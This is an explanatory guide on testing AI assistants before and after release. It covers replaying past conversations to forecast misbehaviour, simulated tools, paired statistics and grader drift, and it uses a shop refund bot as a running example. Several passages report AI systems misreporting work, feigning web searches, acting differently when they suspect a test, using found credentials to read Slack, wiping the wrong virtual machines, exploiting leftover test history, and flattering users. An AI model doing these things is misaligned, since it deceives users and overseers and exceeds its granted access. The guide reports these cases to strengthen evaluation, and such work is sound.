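4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader for each one, and count how often it flags a reply. That share is the forecast.
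5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. Check whether the list missed anything, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts came.

For the shop, one sampled message might be a customer's third, claiming that an employee promised a refund. The new model receives the three messages and the old assistant's two replies, then writes its own reply. If it wrongly approves a refund in 10 of 20,000 replays, the forecast is one wrongful approval per 2,000 replies. At five replies per conversation, 50,000 conversations a month would produce about 125 wrongful approvals, far above the owner's limit of ten.

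The shop should also replace names and addresses before it replays anything. It has to use the same replacements in the messages and the order records, or the model may refuse refunds because the names don't match.

The method replays one reply at a time, so it can't show how a customer who is after money will adapt to the new model's answers. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments, but those forecasts were mostly for ChatGPT.

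### What the forecasts got right

Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4), using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used a language model to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, lying about what a tool returned, and falsely claiming to have finished work. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

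The main baseline was a set of hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used these tests for launch decisions. They cover nine kinds of disallowed content, and comparing each kind across three changes of model gives 27 comparisons. For each, the researchers checked whether the method had correctly predicted a rise or a fall.

| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Hard prompts right |
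|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Simulation did much better than the hard prompts on the large changes, which matter most. But three of the hard prompts' six misses on those changes were ties, because no model produced any extremist content on the hard prompts and so they could not predict a direction. Without the extremism comparisons, simulation got 9 of 10 right and the hard prompts got 7. A test that every model passes has a real weakness, since it can't detect a rise, but ten comparisons are too few to show that simulation is better at predicting changes in the other behaviors.

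The method also forecasts how often a behaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7.

### Where they failed

For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the simulation with a baseline forecast that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2, and found no overall gain from simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this good for simulation about two thirds of the time.

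Williams and colleagues point out that simulation was more accurate than a no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. This comparison favours simulation, because choosing behaviours that changed that much guarantees that a no-change forecast will be wrong by at least 1.5 times for each of them. For the other nine behaviours, the no-change forecast was wrong by less than 1.5 times, and simulation was more accurate for only three. Before release, nobody knows which group a behaviour will fall into. The better argument for simulation is that a no-change forecast can never warn developers of a change, so simulation may still be worth having even if its average accuracy is similar.

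The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate under GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a drop of more than 80%, but the rate roughly tripled.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit in step 3 works. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it in a later simulation of that release. An audit before launch would have caught the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT during this period. But this is a single case of a fairly common behaviour, so it provides little evidence about how well the audit finds rarer ones.

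The GPT-5.4 forecasts were only partly made in advance. The team registered its first forecasts in March 2026, before the release. It registered revised ones in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, and later corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes. For the comparison of rates with the hard prompts, the p-value was 0.13 with the first forecasts, 0.006 with the revised ones and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues publish all three p-values and say that the last does not count as confirmation.

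### An unfaithful replay or changed usage

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these two causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from both its own users and GPT-5.2's users. The invented figures below show how this separates them.

| What the graders measure | Cases per 100,000 replies |
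|---|---|
| New model in real use | 20 |
| New model, replaying its own users' conversations | 10 |
| New model, replaying the old model's conversations (the forecast) | 15 |

The first two rows involve the same model and the same kind of conversation, so the gap between them must come from the replay environment, which halves the rate. The last two rows differ only in whose conversations the model received, and the older conversations raise the rate by half. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 15 looks decent. Fixing only the environment would raise the forecast to 30 and make it less accurate.

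In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect environment would have reduced the biggest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between how their replay software and the live product generated replies, which they have since fixed.

A developer can check the environment before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations, where the real rates are known. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and found a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as misreporting work. The shop can do the same with its current model, and if the live records contain twice as many wrongful approvals as the replay, it should fix the replay before relying on it to test a new model.

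Changed usage is harder to deal with because nobody can measure it until after release. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, so Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. Recent data can't help with changes that the new model itself causes. For example, customers who learn that the new assistant can read photographs will start sending pictures of damaged goods, which don't appear in last month's conversations.

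Changes to simulation software can easily prevent a team from comparing its forecasts fairly with what happens after release. OpenAI made forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed its software so much that it could no longer check them fairly. A team can avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old graders and replay software until it has scored the forecasts.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as when Claude models attacked real systems that they had treated as part of an exercise. Replayed conversations contain few signs of a test because real people wrote them for their own reasons.

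Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of testing in three ways. A separate copy of the model read finished conversations and classified each as real use or a test. Other copies searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
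|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests |
| Reasoning concerns grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real conversations often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

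The detector's near-perfect score on conventional tests shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, but not whether it was thinking about being tested while it worked. The other two measures are better evidence of that thinking, and they vary widely between tests. Under 2% of the reasoning concerned grading on one public set of mathematics problems, compared with 62% in scenarios meant to tempt a model into scheming. Test awareness is therefore a bigger problem for measuring a model's honesty than for measuring its mathematical ability. All of these figures exclude any awareness the model does not write down.

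### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat reply has no side effects, but an agent acts through tools. If the shop connected the new model to the live payment service, the replay could pay out real money. Connecting it to the live order database would distort the test in a way that is harder to notice. An order refunded in June now shows the refund, so the new model would decline to pay and appear careful, even though paying was the right answer in June.

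OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents, and equipped the simulator with four aids:

- the original conversation, so that it can repeat the real result when the new model makes the same tool call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands
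- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four aids. A judge that could not tell them apart would do so 50% of the time.

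Later releases did slightly worse on this measure. The simulated version won 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, though a newer model did the judging, so the simulation may not have deteriorated. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring inside the company found an increase of similar size. In one such case, a user approved deleting three virtual machines, but the model couldn't find them and wiped three others instead. The agreement between forecast and monitoring is encouraging for the method, but OpenAI did not publish the rates, and some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

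OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a comparison in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continued the same 54,218 tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned, a difference too large to be chance. In one of the 34, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did, so the lower total hid one behaviour that got worse.

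Evaluation awareness complicates the comparison. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mix of models, so the gap could reflect Astra's own habits or flaws in the simulation. Measuring awareness in Astra's real use would help to settle which. Unexpected events may also contribute to awareness. According to a comment under *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a forum post with the same title as the study, tool errors can make models suspect a test in real use as well as in simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags, compared with 53% fewer before the exclusion.

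The shop's tools are simple enough for an ordinary program to imitate, without a language model. The program can load each order as it stood when the customer wrote and accept payments without moving money. It should update the record overnight, as the live database does, because updating it immediately would repeat the mistake that let the assistant refund customers twice.

### Failures too rare to replay

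If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance that a million replays include at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

So the developer would see no cases about nine times in ten. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing one would take about 30 million replays, and the audit would still have to detect it. OpenAI says the practical limit in its experiments is behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages, and it recommends keeping adversarial testing for anything rarer. Williams and colleagues also suggest stratified sampling to estimate such risks.

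Replaying a month's conversations is enough to test the shop's limit of one wrong refund in 5,000 conversations. If the new model fails exactly that often, replaying every reply from the month's 50,000 conversations should reveal about ten wrong refunds. The replay would probably miss a trick that one customer in a million knows, and it can't contain tricks that work only on the new model.

### Shadow running

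In shadow running, a candidate system receives live inputs at the same time as the current one, but only the current system's outputs take effect. The shop would send each incoming message to both assistants, show the customer the current assistant's reply, and store the new assistant's reply alongside it. The new assistant can read live orders, but its payments must go to a dummy service that records the amount and moves no money.

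Shadow running doesn't require the team to reconstruct old records, because the order database is in its true state when the message arrives. It also exposes problems that a replay may miss, such as slow responses at busy times. But it collects evidence only as fast as new messages arrive, and the team can't easily repeat it after changing the candidate. It makes sense to replay first, fix any problems found, and then shadow the version that the shop hopes to launch.

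To save effort, the shop's staff can read every conversation in which the two assistants would have paid different amounts, and only a random sample of the rest. If the assistants agree 99% of the time, they differ in 500 of the 50,000 conversations. Staff should still check the sample because both assistants may have chosen the same wrong amount.

Like a replay, shadow running cannot show how customers respond to the new assistant. If the new assistant would have refused a refund that the current one paid, the customer never sees the refusal, so they can't argue with it. Only a real release can test these reactions, which is one reason to begin with a small share of customers.

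### Teams without past traffic

A new product has no past conversations, and outside researchers seldom have access to a developer's. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their conversations. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This accuracy is useful for roughly ranking risks but too low for a close decision between two models.

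Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that predictions from WildChat, a public chat dataset, had errors about 37 times as large for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools, as for other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats (about two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages), so it contains little of what agents do.

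Researchers can use public data to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, the auditing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. This is surprising because Petri tests for serious misconduct in invented scenarios, while WildChat consists of everyday conversations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly measure general quality, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare, serious failures. They also acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models.

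All the evidence on accuracy described here comes from OpenAI staff, who studied OpenAI's models with OpenAI's graders. Williams and colleagues invite other companies to check how well public conversations predict the behaviour of those companies' own models. A replication would be most informative if the developer published its forecasts before release and scored them with the same graders afterwards. OpenAI did not fully do this for GPT-5.4.

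For the refund assistant's first launch, the best substitute is the shop's own correspondence. The shop can replay refund requests that staff have answered over the years, or have the assistant shadow the staff and compare its decisions with theirs. These requests will be realistic, but the mix may change once refunds are instant.

The shop can also test whole conversations by having a language model play a customer, such as a buyer who lost a parcel and grows impatient. OpenAI similarly tests its models on conversations about mental health and self-harm, where problems may appear only after many messages, and scores every reply instead of just the last. It makes its simulated users deliberately difficult, so it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The shop should not assume its own results represent ordinary use either until it can compare them with real conversations,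 because a simulated customer may give up after one polite refusal when a real one would write back five times.

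## Running the checks throughout development

A test result applies only to the version tested, so the shop has to retest the refund assistant after every change. Suppose a test conversation costs 10 cents in computing and a replayed reply costs 2 cents. The full set of tests would then cost about $2,000, and running it after each of 60 edits a month would cost $120,000. The shop therefore runs the expensive tests rarely and relies mostly on cheaper checks, such as replayed replies.

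### A schedule for the refund assistant

| When | What runs | Cost | Owner | What a failure stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | Data rules, contract tests and 40 short conversations | $4 | The engineer making the change | Adding the change to the shared code |
| Every night | 100 edge cases, four runs each, including tool faults and long conversations | $40 | Data analyst | Building a release candidate |
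| Each release candidate | 16,000 conversations, 20,000 replayed replies, and adversarial testing | $2,000 and 32 hours of testers' time | Product manager | The release |

With one release a month, computing costs about $3,400. Frequent checks also make faults easier to trace. At two edits a day, a failure that first appears overnight has two likely causes, while one that first appears at the end of the month has 60.

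Some changes need a wider rerun whenever they happen.

| Change | What to rerun | Cost | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Everything | $2,000 and testers' time | Product manager |
| Instructions | The nightly set, on the old and new instructions | $80 | Product manager |
| Tool | Contract and fault tests on the tool, then the nightly set | $40 and a small live payment | Payments engineer |
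| Data source | Data rules, a comparison of old and new records, then the nightly set | $40 | Data analyst |
| Permissions, such as a higher refund limit | Boundary tests, the nightly set and adversarial testing | $40 and testers' time | Security lead |

The shop holds each change until the rerun tests pass. It cannot hold back a model update that its supplier makes without notice, but it can send all refund requests to staff until the tests have finished.

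### The ML Test Score, and what agents add

*The ML Test Score*, published in 2017 by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, is an early checklist for this kind of work. It lists 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with totals of 6, 5, 5 and 1 scores 1, which on the paper's scale means there may be serious holes.

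Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that none of the 28 tests was in place at more than 80% of them. One team discovered that a thousand-line file that computed its model's inputs had no tests. Few teams checked that features match between training and use, although mismatches had caused problems for many teams. The interviews are good evidence that a checklist reveals gaps, but the researchers did not compare scores with later failures, so it is unclear how many failures a team prevents by closing those gaps.

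The checklist was written for models that make predictions, but an agent also changes its environment. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, recommends checking the final state (whether the refund exists in the payment record) as well as what the agent told the customer. Each run also has to start from a clean copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left by earlier runs. The shop has to reset every order between runs, or the assistant will find refunds from earlier tests.

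Anthropic advises grading the result rather than the exact steps, because agents often find valid routes the test's author didn't expect. The refund assistant needs an exception, because it must never pay before checking the order. In a simulated airline task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and failed the test. Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer, but a shop might well want its own tests to fail an agent that uses such a loophole.

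### Comparing a new version with the old one

An assistant's results vary from run to run, so a slightly lower score may be due to chance. The team can detect smaller declines by giving both versions the same conversations and comparing them case by case. Here is an invented result for 400 conversations.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 344 | 16 |
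| Old version fails | 4 | 36 |

The old version passes 90% of the 400 test conversations and the new one passes 87% of the same set. If each version had faced a different set of 400, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. But the two versions got the same result in 380 conversations, so only the other 20 help show which is better. The old version passed 16 of those and the new one passed the other four. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

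Repeated runs also help, because they average out the randomness in each answer. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for a set of 164 programming problems. If analysts run each problem once and don't pair the two models' results by problem, the models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

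Teams can easily plan too small a paired test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common shortcut with standard sample-size calculators that gives half the number of questions needed. In the paper's example, the test needs about 1,028 questions.

The team also has to decide in advance how large a decline to accept. Breck and colleagues suggest combining a limit on the change since the last version, such as one percentage point, with a fixed limit, such as an error rate below 5% on each important slice, which guards against slow declines.

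Some results do not show whether a decline is acceptable. In the example above, the 95% confidence interval for the change is a drop of 0.8 to 5.2 points. If the shop accepts a drop of up to 2 points, the new version is probably worse but may still be acceptable. *AgentAssay* adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such cases, so that the team runs more tests instead of guessing.

Running more tests can be expensive. *AgentAssay* estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in the pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. Checking 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents that cost $5 to $15 a run, but only $500 at the shop's 10 cents a run. The estimate is about right if the team already knows that the old version passes 90% of the time. If it has to measure both versions, it needs over 200 runs of each. A sequential test reduces the cost by checking the results after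 each run and stopping once the evidence is clear. This saved 78% of runs in the paper's experiments. The team needs a method designed for this, because repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test makes false alarms more likely.

### Too many alarms

A false alarm is a report that the assistant has got worse when it has not. If the shop runs 200 independent checks a night, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

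1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Engineers who see failures almost every morning will soon stop investigating them. The shop could use a stricter rule for flagging failures, but any such rule makes some real faults harder to catch.

| Rule for stopping a version | Chance of a false alarm each night | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any check fails | 87% | Least of the four |
| Any check fails at a stricter limit (0.025% false alarms each) | 5% | Small declines, unless each check uses more runs |
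| A check fails, then fails again on a rerun | 2% | A fault that appears in half of runs, three times out of four |
| At least six checks fail | Under 2% | A fault that affects only one check |

In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking code changes because of a single noisy run. They recommend running checks in batches and tracking the overall pass rate. This works well for qualities such as politeness, but it is risky for payments. If the assistant refunds an order twice in one of four runs, it has a real fault even if the rerun passes.

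The shop could therefore let a failed contract test block a change immediately, since these tests should give the same result every time. It could rerun failed conversations before blocking a change, but have a person read every conversation that led to a wrongful payment, even if the rerun passes.

### Three bugs that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains how three faults in the software that runs Claude made some of its answers worse in August and early September.

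Starting on August 5, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among servers made this more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of the model's requests. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

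A configuration mistake on August 25 occasionally made several models insert out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. At about the same time, new code for choosing the next word exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Engineers had removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had also been hiding this fault. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

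Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. It says these didn't reveal the problem partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its scores changed little. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. The company admits that it also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

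A quality score was also a poor way to find the routing fault. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the score can fall by at most 0.8 points, even if all those answers are wrong. A check that recorded which type of server handled each request would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one misrouted request among 500.

Anthropic fixed or reversed the changes and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems.

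In March and April 2026, three more changes made Claude worse for some users, this time in products such as its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one as a deliberate trade of quality for speed, which the company reversed after complaints. Another was a bug that kept clearing the model's old reasoning at every turn, when the software was supposed to clear it only once after a user returned from an hour away. Code reviews, automated tests and staff use all missed the bug, partly because it happened only in sessions that had been idle.

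The remaining change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of testing showed no decline, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to these instructions, and tests the effect of removing individual lines. For the same reason, the shop's schedule includes rerunning the nightly set after edits to the instructions.

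### Checking that the checks work

A check that can never fail gives the same result as a working check on a system without faults. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent with 827 automated checks, 67 of which had done nothing for months. The program looked for each check's code in one field, but the code for those 67 was in another, so it ran an empty instruction and recorded a pass. Wu found this only after deliberately introducing a fault that should have made a new check fail.

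*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines a measurement as blind to a failure if its values look normal while the system is failing and no other signal reveals the failure. The definition is useful, but the paper's evidence on how often this happens is weak. Its abstract refers to 50 real incidents, although 14 are synthetic. Bajaj classes 19 of the other 36 (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert revealed them. Five of these 19 are failures of evaluation itself, which the paper treats as silent by definition. Excluding them lowers the share to 45%.

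Bajaj alone judged which incidents were silent. A second person checked 20 cases, but only for the type of failure. The sources include the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon system, which was accounting software, not AI. In one worked example, the paper says a system has used 50% of its permitted failures, but the paper's formula gives 5%. Wu's single case is a better reason to test the checks, because it shows exactly how they stopped working.

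Engineers call a deliberately introduced fault a seeded fault. *AgentAssay* proposes seeding them in an agent's instructions, tools, model and context.

| Where | Seeded fault | What should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Delete the 30-day limit on returns | The test for day 31 |
| Tools | Return yesterday's order record | The test for duplicate refunds |
| Model | Substitute a much weaker model | The comparison with the old version |
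| Context | Remove the first ten messages | The long-conversation tests |

If the tests catch 16 of 20 seeded faults, the team can write new tests for the other four. The 80% catch rate may not hold for real faults, because people can seed only the faults they think of.

The team should also compare a version with itself. Any decline this finds is a false alarm, so frequent alarms mean the limits are too tight. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test and cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A team that relies on those standard errors will see far more false alarms than it planned for.

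### Graders that change their standards

Teams often use a fixed language model as a grader and assume that its mistakes affect every version of their system equally. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this assumption on 35 versions of a coding agent. Three language models judged whether each code change solved a problem, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of running the project's tests. For a typical version, the graders accepted between 40% and 66% of the changes that failed the tests. They accepted more of the failed changes from stronger versions, probably because those changes were more convincing.

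This can hide a decline. Suppose the old assistant fails in 10% of conversations and the grader catches 80% of the failures, while the new one fails in 12% and the grader catches 60%. The measured failure rate falls from 8% to 7.2%, although the assistant has got worse.

Measuring the grader's mistakes on the old version and correcting for them may not help. If the grader accepts a share *t* of good replies and *f* of bad ones, and accepts a share *q* of all the new version's replies, the corrected success rate is:

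(q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the grader accepted 90% of the old version's good replies and 60% of its bad ones. The new version gives good replies 70% of the time, but its bad replies are more convincing, and the grader accepts 66% of them. It accepts 0.9 × 70% + 0.66 × 30% = 82.8% of all replies. The formula then estimates the share of good replies as (82.8% − 60%) / (90% − 60%) = 76%, which is six points too high. Accepting more of the bad replies added only 1.8 points to the overall acceptance rate, but dividing by 0.3 more than tripled that error. In Li's data on coding agents, this correction increased the average error in comparing versions from 3.8 points to 19.5.

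Li also had four graders compare two customer-service agents. One grader preferred the agent that scored nine points lower on the benchmark, because it penalised the other agent for a procedural habit that did not affect the official score. The habit may matter to some businesses, so the team has to examine such disagreements before deciding which score to trust.

For each release, the shop could have two employees grade the same 200 conversations, half from each version, before they see the grading model's verdicts. Anthropic recommends letting a grading model answer "unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

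Low scores need checking too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found faults in the test, such as a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the listed answer was 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic thinks that if a leading model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the task is more likely broken than too hard.

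### From one incident to a family of tests

For example, the assistant refunded the whole $45 card payment when a customer returned one item from an order of three $30 items, paid half by card and half by gift card. A test that repeats this conversation would catch only the same mistake in the same words, so the team writes a set of related tests based on it.

| Test | Correct refund |
|---|---|
| The original request and three rewordings | $15 to the card, $15 to the gift card |
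| Two of the three items | $30 to each |
| One item, when the gift card paid 90% of the order | $3 to the card, $27 to the gift card |
| One item, after an earlier return of another | $15 to each |
| All three items | $45 to each |

The last test matters because an assistant that had learned never to refund a full card payment would pass all the others.

The incident also disproved the assumption that the assistant could work out how to divide a refund. The team moves this calculation to the payment service and updates the register to match.

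| Assumption | Owner | Check | If it proves false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment service divides each refund correctly | Payments engineer | Return one item from a live order with two payment methods | Staff handle these orders |

Wu recommends turning each lesson into a general rule and then into an automatic check. In one case, developers added a missing line to a program, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. For the shop, the rule is that the assistant never divides a refund itself. The check compares every refund in every test with how the customer paid, so it would also catch the error on an instalment order that nobody had thought to test.

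Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but that in 13 cases the checks added afterwards would block at least half of the problem's recurrences. The first result was almost guaranteed, because the study included only failures that the checks had missed. The person who ran the system also judged the results, with help from an AI model that had helped build the system. The pattern is still plausible, because regression tests mainly protect against failures that someone has already seen.

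A new team can start with a small set of checks. Mullen and Gunderman suggest writing the first one for a single recent mistake, and Anthropic says 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures are enough to begin with.

### How test suites wear out

Tests become outdated when the product changes. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 45, the old test for day 31 will fail an assistant that correctly approves a refund. Each test needs an owner who updates it when the policy changes. At Anthropic, a central team maintains the testing software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tests.

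A test can also become too easy to show improvement. Anthropic moves such tests into a regression suite, where nearly all should pass and any drop in the pass rate is a warning. The team then writes harder tests to measure progress.

People can also fit the assistant to its tests, deliberately or not. Mullen and Gunderman describe a loop in which a language model rewrites its own instructions until a failing test passes, while the other tests are used to check for new faults. This saves work, but the loop can produce instructions that work on the tests but on little else. To detect this, the shop's data analyst can randomly set aside 500 conversations, hide them from everyone who edits the assistant, and run them only on release candidates. If the assistant passes 97% of the visible conversations and 90% of the hidden ones, the team has probably fitted its instructions to the tests. Once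 the analyst shows the team a hidden conversation to help it fix a failure, the analyst needs to replace that conversation with a new one.

The shop's staff should also regularly read some ordinary conversations. In Wu's study, people noticed about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the system sent them. In one case, the model had used error messages to invent a report of a crisis at Hugging Face. The study focused on failures that automated checks had missed, which makes people look better by comparison, but half an hour of reading a week is little work.

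## Deciding whether to release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after getting mostly good test results. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed the update before release. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experts also talked to the model in what staff called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. Finally, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how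 people respond to two versions. Nothing in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, the training score that had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest reply 10 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 4 points to the flattering reply. The honest reply still leads by 6 points with any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 2 with all three.

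OpenAI did test the combined model, so the usual advice to test changes together would not have been enough. The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault because it judged the model by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating that one of the changes had trained it on. If people reward flattery, ratings improve in both training and testing as the model gets worse. The shop would have the same problem if it judged its refund assistant by customer satisfaction, because customers who get refunds they aren't owed are usually pleased.

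Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI says it had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says the team responsible for the model's tone found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management reportedly approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. In both accounts, favourable data from users outweighed the experts' judgement.

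OpenAI had received an earlier warning from outside the company. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that in March its leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with behavior, such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of small updates.

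OpenAI has kept at least some of these promises. Its *GPT-5 System Card* reports "significant advances" in minimizing sycophancy. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) documents a smaller update that cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%, though OpenAI published the addendum 24 days after the update. By November 2026, models also had to go through alignment tests before staff could use them outside a closed research environment. But better scores do not show that OpenAI would now stop a launch because an expert was uneasy, which is the hardest promise to keep.

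### Rules to agree before the results

A release gate stops a candidate until it passes stated checks or somebody signs an exception. The shop can write the gate's rules before the final tests start.

| Evidence | Release if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 random conversations | No wrong refunds | Fix the cause and test on new conversations |
| Each language | Enough tests to support the owner's limit | Staff handle that language |
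| 300 new adversarial conversations | No wrongful refunds | Repair and retest |
| Reviewers' warnings | Each has a test result or a signed answer | Hold the launch |

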